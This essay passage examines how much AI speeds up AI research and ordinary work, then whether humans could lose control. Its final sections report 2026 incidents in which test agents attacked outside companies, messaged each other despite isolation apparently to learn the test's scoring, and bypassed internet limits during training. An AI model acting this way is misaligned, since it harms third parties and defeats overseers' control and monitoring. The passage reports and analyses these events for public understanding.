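METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most thorough outside check so far. METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, where they had access to internal data and held about fifteen interviews with employees. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

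METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. The estimate relies partly on AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. AECI scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

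That interval covers only statistical error. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a summary of the findings, gives a range of 1.1 to 2.9 across different methods of analysis, and a figure of 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. To explain the lower figure, METR considers that the index may have scored Anthropic's earlier models too low, which would make the later rise look too steep, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

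The result also depends on models that only Anthropic has. The newsletter writer thezvi says the public models alone could still be explained by a single jump with Mythos and no other change of pace. Recent internal models make that explanation much harder to defend, and including them raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. METR acknowledges that the index measures tasks that are easy to check and that the earlier pace may have been unusually slow. Either could make the acceleration look larger than it is.

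Showing that AI caused the acceleration is harder still. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause it. It thinks other causes probably played a large part in late 2025, but guesses that AI now accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. On the simplest reading of that guess, a doubled pace would fall to 1.2 times the old one if Anthropic's researchers stopped using AI. Progress with AI would therefore be about 1.7 times as fast as progress without it.

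Staff reported much larger gains in their own productivity. In informal Slack polls, users of the most capable internal model said they were on average about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, double what staff had reported with Mythos 5 a few months earlier, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR considered these polls very weak evidence, because people answered with little effort and one person's gain isn't the same as the company's. In a larger METR survey at the start of 2026, listed in METR's *Featured Research*, 349 technical workers reported a median gain of 1.4 to 2 times in the value of their work, and METR gave reasons to doubt even that figure.

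Twelvefold staff and twofold progress could be consistent. In the earlier example, where experiments took up a fixed half of the time, a twelvefold gain in the rest of the work produced an overall gain of only 1.8. But this shows only that both figures could be right, and a person who overestimates her productivity would give the same answer in a poll.

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam reports another explanation from the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. They leave AI's contribution open. Naam adds that, judging by the public record, Anthropic was partly catching up with its competitors. METR's finding about training compute doesn't rule out growth in other inputs, since a company can also hire more people or run more experiments. METR's judgement carries more weight than an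 outsider's because it saw data on headcount and computing power, but outsiders can't see how it reached 80%.

OpenAI's figures look less dramatic. On its own version of the Epoch index, its best models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025. That is only about 17% faster than the 14 points a year Epoch AI estimates for the industry since late 2024, even though OpenAI's researchers use agents heavily. The comparison is rough, because OpenAI's models score higher on OpenAI's version of the index and because Epoch's estimate already includes the faster progress that came with reasoning models. Still, if heavy use of AI were enough to double the pace of progress, OpenAI's figures would probably show it more clearly.

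### What Anthropic had said in August

In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic said that AI made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Anthropic was less certain in the private version, where its central estimate was just under two, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). It thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but still found it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private version.

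METR judged that Anthropic's public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to an Associated Press story published by KSL, *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that its models as of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

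Two of Anthropic's system cards also estimate the speed-up. The Claude Opus 5.5 card, published in September, puts it at 1.5 times or more, and the Haiku 5.5 card puts it at 1.7 times. METR's *Updates* lists an independent pre-release evaluation of Opus 5.5, but testing one finished model can't show how quickly a company is improving the next.

These estimates conflict less than they seem to, because they describe different months and partly different things. Anthropic's August statement was about how much AI sped up its research, while METR's doubling covers all causes. If AI accounts for only 80% of the doubling, its contribution in October could still have been below a factor of two. The criticism of the August report still seems fair, because "about two" informs readers better than "less than two" when the central estimate is just under two and the uncertainty is large.

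### What nobody outside can check

METR sent Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to remove anything non-public, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could publish its main conclusions and disclose that they depended on redacted material. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the redactions in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) printed in full. He said the details were commercially sensitive and could show others how to go faster. He also accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

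McCandlish's reason is serious, since a recipe for faster AI research would increase the risk METR was investigating. But Anthropic redacted analysis that bears on whether the acceleration will continue. METR saw no evidence of major bottlenecks in algorithms, computing power or data over the next 12 months, though it changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times as it received more information, and said it was not confident. Without the analysis behind this finding, economists who expect experiments to become the bottleneck can't examine the best available evidence against their view.

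Nearly everything else comes from the companies. Anthropic supplied the share of code and the share of work that Claude leads, and OpenAI supplied its success rates and its account of who had the ideas. A company that sells AI benefits from appearing to make fast progress, particularly before a stock market launch. But a company that has set a safety threshold also has a reason to report figures just below it, so outsiders can't assume that the errors all go in the same direction.

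METR's study is more credible because its team had not expected substantial acceleration, according to thezvi. It is also more credible because METR disclosed disagreement within the team, which AP's account in NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* mentions. A second group with the same access could test whether the 80% figure depends on who is judging.

### Two papers that the experts rejected

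Most of the measured progress is on tasks that someone else has already defined. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (Kirgis, Schwartz and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents could decide for themselves how to answer a research question. The researchers behind two unpublished AI papers wrote down their main questions, and agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing to answer each question and write a paper. The answers weren't online, so the agents couldn't look them up or have seen them in training.

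The agents handled the engineering, but the original authors unambiguously rejected both papers. Kirgis and colleagues spent more than a hundred hours reading the agents' logs to find out why. The agents had proposed some directions that impressed the experts, then quickly dropped them on the basis of poor or artificial data. They gave up their most ambitious goals within the first day and never fundamentally changed course. Both agents stopped with more than half the budget for AI use unspent and hours left before the deadline.

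When an AI reviewer pointed out problems that the experts later raised too, the agents mostly added caveats to their existing findings instead of trying something new. They didn't make good use of the criticism, money and time they had, which is a different failure from not knowing enough.

Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers had reasons to be strict. They knew AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred the approach they had spent months on themselves. No human team tried the same questions in six days, so we don't know how often capable people would have passed. The experiment also dates from July, and newer models may have better judgement. But better engineering alone would not have made either paper acceptable.

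The study fits what insiders report. Anthropic staff told METR that AI mainly assisted people and made few fully autonomous contributions, although METR saw some signs that this would change soon. At OpenAI, people still set the priorities and decide which results to pursue. AI can speed up research at an organisation like this even if the organisation is not close to doing research without people.

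### Naam's gap between benchmarks and real work

Ramez Naam argues that figures from real work contradict forecasts of imminent superintelligence. From company data, he calculates that AI succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after raising OpenAI's figure to allow for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools. Extrapolations from benchmarks give task lengths of about six hours for Google and nine for OpenAI, which are 41 and 33 times as long. He also finds that the task length at OpenAI grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts predicted, so he expects the gap to widen.

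Part of the gap may come from METR's use of generally skilled programmers, who can take up to ten times as long as specialists. Naam acknowledges this and notes that his gaps are larger than tenfold, but a tenfold adjustment would reduce them to about threefold and fourfold. At a doubling every 3.6 months, the benchmarks would then be six or seven months ahead of real work.

The trend also looks quite different at another success rate. One can fit a rough version of METR's curve to OpenAI's published success rates by treating OpenAI's two groups of tasks as 2.8 and 5.7 hours long, the midpoints of their ranges on a logarithmic scale.

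| Month | Length at 50% success | Length at 80% success |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | 51 minutes | 13 minutes |
| October 2026 | 2 hours 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

At a 50% success rate, the horizon doubles about every five months, not much slower than on METR's tasks, but at 80% it hardly grows. The exact minutes are unreliable because each curve is based on two numbers and the 80% column extrapolates to tasks far shorter than those in either group. Still, agents seem to have become much better at long tasks without becoming much more dependable on short ones, which supports Naam on reliability but undermines the broader claim that real-world progress is slow.

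The best reply to Naam is that an unreliable agent can still save a lot of time. Suppose an agent succeeds 46% of the time on a three-hour task. A researcher spends 20 minutes describing the task and checking the result, and does the work herself if the agent fails. On average this takes her 20 + 0.54 × 180, or 117 minutes, so she is about 1.5 times as fast. On a six-hour task with a 35% success rate, she is about 1.4 times as fast. In practice a failed attempt may contain something useful, which would increase the speedup, or a hidden mistake, which could wipe it out.

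This calculation holds only because the researcher catches the agent's failures. Without her, an agent that completes four out of five short tasks would finish a chain of ten only about 11% of the time, unless it repaired its own mistakes. Naam's figures are therefore much better evidence against research that runs without people than against the claim that AI has already made people's research faster.

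## What happens in ordinary work and the economy

If machines were already the most capable workers, employers would have good reason to give them whole jobs, since a company can run thousands of copies of a model around the clock without paying salaries. At least for work done on a computer, clients should be buying finished projects from machines, software companies should be releasing far more products with the same staff, and people whose skills machines can match should be struggling to get hired. Some of this is happening, but much less than one would expect from the best test scores.

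### Two tests built from paid work

OpenAI's GDPval and the Remote Labor Index both compare a model's work with a professional's on tasks based on real jobs. GPT-5.5 matched or beat the professional on 84.9% of GDPval tasks, according to OpenAI, but on only 6.3% of the projects in the Remote Labor Index.

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) draws its tasks from 44 occupations in the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of American GDP. The occupations were chosen for their high total wages and because people do them mostly on a computer. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the 1,320 tasks based on their own work, such as preparing a price quote for a buyer of medical equipment. A task takes an expert about seven hours on average.

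Other experts from the same occupation judged the results on 220 of the tasks. They saw the request and two or more unlabelled pieces of work, though Grok occasionally referred to itself by name in its work. A typical comparison took over an hour, and two experts agreed 71% of the time. The best model in the 2025 study, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of the comparisons. The best score had reached 74% by February 2026, before GPT-5.5 raised it again. The tables in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* give no GDPval score for the September model, but they show it scoring 41.4% on AutomationBench, another test of professional work, compared with 18.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

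For the Remote Labor Index, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) used projects that freelancers had already completed for clients. According to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, 358 Upwork freelancers supplied the material, and 240 of 550 projects passed checks for completeness and quality. One client wanted a 3D model of an engagement ring with a different stone, and another a one-minute animated advertisement for a tree-care company. The average project took 29 hours and cost $633, though half took 11.5 hours or less.

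Three reviewers compare the AI's work with the freelancer's and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work as at least as good. They agreed 94.4% of the time, but high agreement was likely because nearly every project failed. When the index was launched in October 2025, the best system succeeded on 2.5% of projects, or six out of 240. By July 2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, or about 38 projects, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. The Decoder gives 16.1%, based on the 218 projects that reviewers could assess before the US government restricted access to the model.

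Part of that rise came from better conditions. Brand and Burnham (2026) report in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that the first systems had one hour per project and little of the relevant software. The newest ones had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications, and a second AI agent that criticised their work until it approved the result or the budget ran out. But Claude Opus 4.5 scored only about 4% after the testers had extended the time limit and added software, so better models probably account for much of the later improvement.

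Fable 5's spending limit was $150 per project. If every attempt cost that much, each acceptable result would cost about $950, including the failed attempts. That is more than the average freelancer's fee, and someone would still have to check which results were acceptable. Many attempts presumably cost less, but a client could rationally keep hiring freelancers even though Fable 5 sometimes matches them.

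### Why the scores are so far apart

Task length probably doesn't explain the difference between models' results on the Remote Labor Index and GDPval, even though the average project in the index takes people four times as long as a GDPval task. The Center for AI Safety found that models' success on the index didn't fall as human working time rose. Models failed at some jobs that are quick for a professional, such as transcribing music, and took only minutes to finish some coding jobs that would take a person hours. METR's time horizon therefore doesn't apply to this kind of work.

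The kind of output matters more. GDPval tasks mostly end in a document, a spreadsheet or an email. Reviewers of the Remote Labor Index must be able to see or hear the result, so the index leans heavily towards design, animation and 3D modelling, where all the models are weaker. On one project, GPT-5.5 had to build a 3D model of a redesigned bathroom and produce a realistic picture of it. It delivered a crude, malformed model and an attractive picture from an image generator that didn't show that model.

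An automated judge can miss this kind of fault if it doesn't open the 3D file in the right program. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and tuned it to match human verdicts on older models. It then passed GPT-5.5's work on 17.9% of projects, almost three times the pass rate human judges gave. It still ranked the models in roughly the right order, so it could be used to track progress but not to measure the quality of the work.

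GDPval also makes the work easier by including everything the model needs to know in the request. Patwardhan and colleagues found that scores fell when they supplied less context. The Remote Labor Index similarly leaves out projects that require talking to the client. In real jobs, people often spend much of their time finding out what the client wants. Brand and Burnham therefore expect models that score highly to change jobs more than replace them, with people spending less time producing work and more time delegating and checking it.

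A much larger study suggests that progress on written work is broad. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) collected over 60,000 evaluations in which experienced workers judged AI's performance on more than 6,000 text-based tasks. They found that AI improved continuously across many tasks, with little sign of sudden jumps on a few. GDPval's scores fit that pattern better than those of the Remote Labor Index, where the best score stayed in single figures until Fable 5 almost doubled it.

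### Programmers with and without AI

AI should affect output first in programming, because models are good at it and programmers adopted the tools early. However, AI made programmers slower in METR's first trial, described in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). Sixteen developers listed 246 tasks in mature projects they had worked on for an average of five years, and each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. The developers took 19% longer when AI was allowed, but afterwards believed it had cut their time by 20%.

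That trial tested tools from early 2025. METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. AI cut task time by an estimated 18% for the ten developers who had returned from the first trial and by 4% for the 47 new recruits. Both results are consistent with AI having no effect, and METR considers the data unreliable, mainly because developers had become unwilling to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of them said they had held back tasks for this reason.

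Suppose a developer has nine tasks that take five hours each with or without AI, and one that takes 20 hours without AI and two with it. Using AI cuts her total from 65 hours to 47, a saving of 28%. If she leaves the tenth task out of the trial, the measured saving is zero. METR therefore thinks its estimates probably understate the benefit. It had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which may have discouraged more of the people who least wanted to give up AI.

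A study inside one company avoids this problem because nobody had to stop using AI. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to double their output within a year, measured by the number of merged pull requests (proposed code changes that colleagues have reviewed and accepted). *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed 196,212 pull requests from 802 developers between January 2024 and April 2026.

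Pull requests per active developer rose 2.09-fold, from 21.2 a month to 44.3, but not all of the increase was due to AI. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after they began using AI, relative to colleagues whose use of AI hadn't changed in the same months. Their main estimate is that AI made each developer's output 1.46 times as large. About 12% came at the start, and the rest came as developers used the tools more. Two other methods, which compared developers only with people who had not yet adopted AI, gave gains of only 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the 5% level. He and colleagues think these estimates are too low because the methods count gains from AI as changes that would have happened over time anyway.

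The typical pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, which suggests that staff did not meet the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. The gain was 44% in repositories created since 2022 but only 12% in older ones, and the smaller gain could be due to chance. This difference may help explain the result of METR's first trial, where everyone worked on mature projects.

Human code review became less thorough as the company sped up. The number of pull requests per reviewer doubled, while the share reviewed by at least one person fell from 89% to 68%. People commented on 21% of pull requests, down from 39%, and AI reviewers took over much of the work. The share of changes that developers later had to undo didn't rise, which is some evidence that quality held up. But a design that makes the program harder to maintain could take years to affect that figure.

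### Much more code, slightly more software

A pull request is an intermediate step, since customers use finished software. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed the whole process for more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the main website for storing and sharing code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier. The table shows the combined effect of three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone.

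| Stage | Output relative to similar developers without the tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Saved sets of changes ("commits") | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Developers wrote 17 times as much code but released only 30% more software. This result is largely consistent with the study by He and colleagues, because a company that counts pull requests is measuring an earlier stage, where the gain is still large.

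Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinking gain to bottlenecks. Someone has to review the code, decide what belongs in the product and prepare a release, and producing more code hardly speeds up that work. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between what AI produces and the human effort that follows. With that value and equal weights in the formula used earlier for researchers and computing power, unlimited code combined with the same human effort would raise output by only 26%. This figure is only an illustration, since their own model links several such stages, but it shows why a better coding AI might barely change the final output.

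Some of the extra code may also have been worth little. Technical workers surveyed by METR reported a median speedup of 3 times, well above the gains they reported in value. This may be because people use AI for extras, such as an interactive display of their data, that would have taken much longer by hand but aren't very important.

Even the 30% may overstate what reached the public. Demirer and colleagues looked at four app marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's, and found that more new apps had appeared since mid-2025. But total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise, and a growing share had almost no users. The new apps might be poor, or good ones might be hard to find among so many.

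These results don't cover software that companies build for their own use, which is a large part of the industry. Quartz (2026) adds that code written today may not ship for weeks or months, so part of the gap between code and releases could close by itself. Autonomous coding agents became widely available only in mid-2025.

### Firms, profits and young workers

AI adoption in the wider economy is growing at a moderate pace. The share of US firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months on the same Census Bureau survey question, according to figures in the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026) and the economist Alex Tabarrok's *AI and Employment* (2026). At that rate, it would take almost five more years to reach half of all firms. But a count of firms can understate how many people use AI, because most firms are small and large ones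 employ many more workers.

*The state of AI in 2026* (McKinsey, 2026) reports that 40% of firms with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. Yet only 37% of firms reported any effect on operating profit. That is lower than one would expect if AI were an outstanding worker, but profit is an imperfect measure of what AI contributes. If every firm in an industry cuts costs with the same tool, competition may force them to lower their prices, and customers rather than shareholders will get most of the benefit. The 37% figure also doesn't show how large the effect was at the firms that reported one.

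The clearest sign that AI may be replacing workers is among young people. In August 2026, Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford University estimated that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. Exposed jobs are those with many tasks that AI could do or help with. Their update's title begins "No Widespread Displacement", so they don't present this as a general loss of jobs to machines.

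AI could plausibly have this effect, because beginners tend to get the well-defined tasks that models do best, while experienced staff decide what needs doing. But programming is one of the most exposed occupations, and technology companies had other reasons to hire fewer beginners, including higher interest rates and overhiring during the pandemic. Some employers may also be hiring fewer beginners because they expect AI to do the work later. That would be an effect of AI on young people, but it wouldn't show that today's models can replace them. Comparing exposed jobs inside and outside the technology industry would help identify the cause, since a gap caused mainly by that industry's troubles should be much smaller elsewhere.

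### Work away from the computer

Neither GDPval nor the Remote Labor Index includes physical work. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* finds that robots still struggle in places that nobody has arranged to suit them. The report makes an exception for autonomous vehicles, which operate on a large scale and have promising early safety records. This partly answers LeCun's complaint about driving, but not his point about how quickly a teenager learns.

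Failures at physical work are weaker evidence about a machine's intelligence than failures at spreadsheet work, because a robot that drops a wet plate may just have a bad hand. But physical work can also require thinking, as when a plumber works out where a leak is coming from in a house she has never seen. The distinction matters less for the economy, because machines that outperformed everyone at desk work would still leave most of the work in construction, nursing and cleaning to people until robots improved.

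### Slow adoption or missing ability

One explanation for the gap between test scores and economic results is slow adoption. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the effects of AI will arrive slowly even when the technology works, because people and organisations need time to change. Electricity is the standard example. Early factory owners often replaced a steam engine with one large electric motor and changed nothing else. The big gains came decades later, when they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory. Computers followed a similar course. He and colleagues cite research showing that computers raised productivity only alongside new skills and reorganised work.

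On the other reading, the economic effects are missing because AI lacks important abilities. Companies have people review code because AI makes mistakes that people catch, and keep people in charge of products because AI is bad at choosing what to build.

Both readings predict the pattern that Demirer and colleagues found, because a human bottleneck could be an old habit or a necessary safeguard. The difference matters for whether humans are still the most capable intelligence. If adoption is merely slow, machines could already outperform people in many occupations without a visible effect on the economy.

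The Remote Labor Index largely removes the problem of adoption, because the model receives a brief and delivers a product without any company having to change its procedures, train its staff or trust a new supplier. Fable 5 still failed on 84% of the projects, so missing ability is a better explanation than slow adoption for visual and multimedia work up to mid-2026. Slow adoption may explain more in written work, since experts in GDPval rated GPT-5.5's deliverables at least as good as a professional's about five times out of six. However, GDPval leaves out the conversations and half-explained requests that are also part of an occupation, and models may be worse at those.

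The timing of gains should also differ. If the models' ability is the limit, output should rise soon after a better model comes out. If people need time to adapt, it should rise with their experience, even when the model stays the same. Demirer and colleagues found that the effects of AI tools followed the major model releases. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the effect grew from about 1.5 times after three months of use to 2 times after nine, which looks like learning, but the models also improved during those months. When He and colleagues tested an imaginary release in August 2025, they found an effect as large as for the real releases, so their data can't separate the two explanations.

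New companies could provide a better test because they have no existing operations to reorganize. If slow adoption is the main obstacle, small firms built around AI should soon release products that used to require a much larger staff, and customers should use them. If those firms also produce a lot of code but few successful products, the limits of the AI itself are more likely to be the problem.

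An established company could run a more direct experiment by giving some teams every new model and keeping others on the same one for two years. If the teams with the old model kept learning to use more of what it could do, that would support the comparison with electricity. If they stopped improving after a few months while the others pulled ahead, their habits were not the main obstacle.

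## Whether being outperformed means giving up control

People often keep authority over others who are more capable than themselves, so it takes a separate argument to show that humans will lose control if AI surpasses them. In many workplaces, people still make the decisions because AI makes too many mistakes to be trusted with them. If that were the only reason, authority would pass to machines as soon as they outperformed people.

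### Gorillas, horses and ants

The best-known argument is Bostrom's comparison with gorillas, which are far stronger than people but now survive only if people let them. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, called this the gorilla problem in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*. He pointed out that the ancestors of today's gorillas also accidentally produced the human line, though this gave gorillas no say in what people do. Delo's *Kako do varne superinteligence*, a Slovenian newspaper article, warns that humanity could soon be in the gorillas' position unless someone solves the problem of control.

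The comparison with gorillas holds even when humans treat them well. Mountain gorilla numbers have grown since the 1980s because people protect them, but the recovery depends on human decisions as much as the decline did.

Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, gave a newer version in October 2026. According to the Ukrainian news site Internetua, he called superintelligence a new species rather than just a tool, because it could maintain and copy itself, and its robots could build factories to make more robots. He said people keep horses because they are useful or pleasant to have around, but destroy ants that get in the way. If robots wanted to cover California with data centres and people tried to stop them demolishing houses, the robots might treat the people as an obstacle without having set out to harm anyone.

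Being useful to a future AI would protect people only until something else could do the same work with fewer resources. The biophysicist Gregory Stock, in *We're the best servants anyone could dream of!*, suggests that such an AI would have no need to get rid of us because we are so useful. But horses were useful too, and American farms went from about 25 million horses and mules in 1920 to about 3 million in 1960 because tractors had taken over their work.

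Both comparisons leave out advantages that gorillas and horses never had. AI developers choose their systems' goals, own the buildings the systems run in, and test many copies before releasing one, though they do all of this imperfectly. The comparisons show that greater intelligence can be enough to gain control when nothing else holds it back, not that it always is. Tegmark's best point is to ask the other side how people would control billions of machines that are smarter and faster than they are and share what they learn almost instantly.

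### Directing people who know more than you do

One answer is that people already keep control over experts who outperform them. A minister who couldn't design a bridge can tell engineers where to build it, cancel the project or dismiss them. Patients can refuse operations that their surgeons recommend. None of these people needs to be cleverer than the expert, because their control rests on money, property, public office and courts. An AI model doesn't acquire any of these just by becoming more capable.

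A minister can keep control over engineers who know more than he does, but the reasons only partly carry over to machines. An engineer needs her salary and fears prosecution, and neither is true of a model. The minister can also ask a rival engineer to check the plans, but a second copy of the same model will probably share the first one's blind spots. In other ways machines are easier to control. An owner can test a model in the same situation a thousand times, read a log of its actions and switch it off without notice.

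To stay in control of a more capable system, people have to notice when it departs from their instructions and be able to stop it without unacceptable losses. Greater ability makes those departures harder to notice. Nat Purser, who works for an institute that wants audits of all frontier developers, says in AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) that it is getting harder to understand why models do what they do. Mint's *People must remain in control of future* quotes OpenAI's leaders as saying that even an AI perfectly aligned with human goals "may also be beyond our control" if it is vastly beyond our understanding.

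The price of stopping depends less on how clever machines are than on how much people have come to rely on them.

### How people could lose influence without a takeover

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) starts by observing that economies and governments serve people partly because they need them. About 60% of American GDP has gone to pay for labour for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. (These figures overlap because one counts income and the other spending.) Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. People therefore have some protection even where they have no vote, because they can strike, boycott or refuse to comply.

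Competition could weaken this protection. Once AI decides well enough, a firm that waits for a person to approve every decision will be slower than one that lets AI decide. Suppose firms that delegate grow 20% a year and firms that insist on human approval grow 5%. If the delegating firms start with a tenth of the market, they will have more than half of it after 17 years, even if no firm changes its policy. Students and employers who expect machines to take over a job also stop investing in the skills for it, so there may later be nobody who can take the job back.

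Institutions would then depend less on people. As wages shrink, strikes lose their force and workers have less to spend. A government funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to keep its citizens educated or content. Companies that gain from automation can spend some of the profits influencing laws and public opinion, which makes it harder for voters to use the state to protect their economic position. Elections could continue, but voters would have much less power to back up their demands.

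Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two kinds of disempowerment. Disempowerment is relative if, for example, the economy grows tenfold while people's share of spending falls from all of it to a fifth. People would then have twice as much to spend but would direct only a fifth of the economy. It becomes absolute if AI systems outbid people for land and energy until people can't afford necessities. Both kinds could happen even if every AI system did exactly what its owner asked, so making individual systems obedient wouldn't be enough to prevent them.

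In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that accounts like this one include only feedback that makes things worse. He expects people to interpret what is happening, organise and fight over it, so the trend could branch or reverse. There is some evidence for this. Local opposition has already stopped American data centre projects, and AP reports that 64% of Americans polled in September thought AI was developing too fast.

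But resistance can fail, and Jedlička argues that a wider range of futures is possible, not that the future will be safe. Kulveit and colleagues also expect some resistance, but they think it would become less effective as economic power shifted. That means people have the most leverage now, while institutions still need them. A law requiring every firm to keep human approval would remove the competitive disadvantage of keeping people in charge within one country, though firms abroad could still gain by delegating more to AI.

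### Decisions that machines already make

According to Kulveit and colleagues, algorithms made a small share of choices in trading, logistics and product recommendation by 2025, but individual people still guided most economic activity. Their argument describes a possible future much more than a measured trend.

Stock trading shows that people can take back some of the control they have delegated. In May 2010, prices on American exchanges collapsed and largely recovered within minutes, too fast for people to intervene. Regulators responded with rules that automatically halt trading in a stock when its price moves too far. They kept their authority over the market but needed another automated system to exercise it, and trading did not return to human speed.

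People also accept results because machines have checked them. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the formal proof of the Riemann Hypothesis before mathematicians understood the argument. People gave up little authority in this case, because they had written the statement themselves, knew what the checking programs tested and could compare the results of several programs. The software company that let AI reviewers take over much of its code review gave up more, because an AI reviewer offers no comparable guarantee and judging whether a design makes sense is part of deciding what the product should be. If the engineers stop reading the code altogether, they may eventually be unable to tell when to overrule the reviewer.

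### What the 2026 incidents show

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the test prompted models to attempt advanced attacks. So the agents were partly following instructions, but nobody had authorised them to attack another company. Democracy Now!'s *Less Regulated Than Sandwiches* adds that OpenAI later disclosed break-ins at several more companies.

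METR's August report found that about 1,200 agents had been exchanging messages, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated from one another, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to find out how the test's scoring worked. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, but OpenAI's report says the company didn't find that its agents were probably responsible until 20 July.

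In September, OpenAI paused training and other work with its most capable models. The Press Trust of India reported that an agent had bypassed limits on its internet access during training, while the Associated Press linked the pause to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer.

These incidents show that large numbers of agents can act outside their authority, and that a leading developer can take a week to notice. They don't show a lasting loss of control, because OpenAI contained the agents and stopped the affected training. A lasting loss would require systems to keep operating after people had tried to shut them down. According to Outlook India, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* judged in February that current systems couldn't evade monitoring, pursue long-term plans and resist shutdown well enough for that. The summer's incidents are a reason to doubt the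 part about monitoring, but they provide less evidence about resisting shutdown.

A model that has been told to attack things in a test may behave differently from one doing a customer's accounts, so these cases don't show how often ordinary agents overstep. But developers use tests to find out whether a model is safe to release, and a test is itself dangerous if agents can escape it.

A bill that Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced two days after OpenAI's disclosure could miss such cases. The AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to keep the ability to shut down their largest commercial systems, and would fine them up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. Broadband Breakfast notes that the bill covers only systems offered to outside customers and incidents outside structured testing. The Hugging Face attack began inside a test of an unreleased model,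 so the bill would apparently not have applied to it.

### Choosing to slow down

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, thinks control could pass to AI by accident or by design. In EconoTimes' *Altman Says People Should Keep Control as AI Capabilities Advance* (2026), he says he and Greg Brockman agree that handing over control would be a "terrible idea". Most people in the public debate seem to accept this and disagree mainly about how much to slow AI development or whether to stop it.

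The strictest proposal is a ban. The *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow as Meta Chief Warns* describes a bill by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar that would ban superintelligence and also pause advanced AI development until federal safety rules exist.

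Staff at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta asked for less in "Pacing the Frontier", a July letter described in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and legal tools for a slowdown, but didn't ask for a slowdown to begin immediately. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) uses "pacing" to mean controlling when AI above a given level of capability gets developed.

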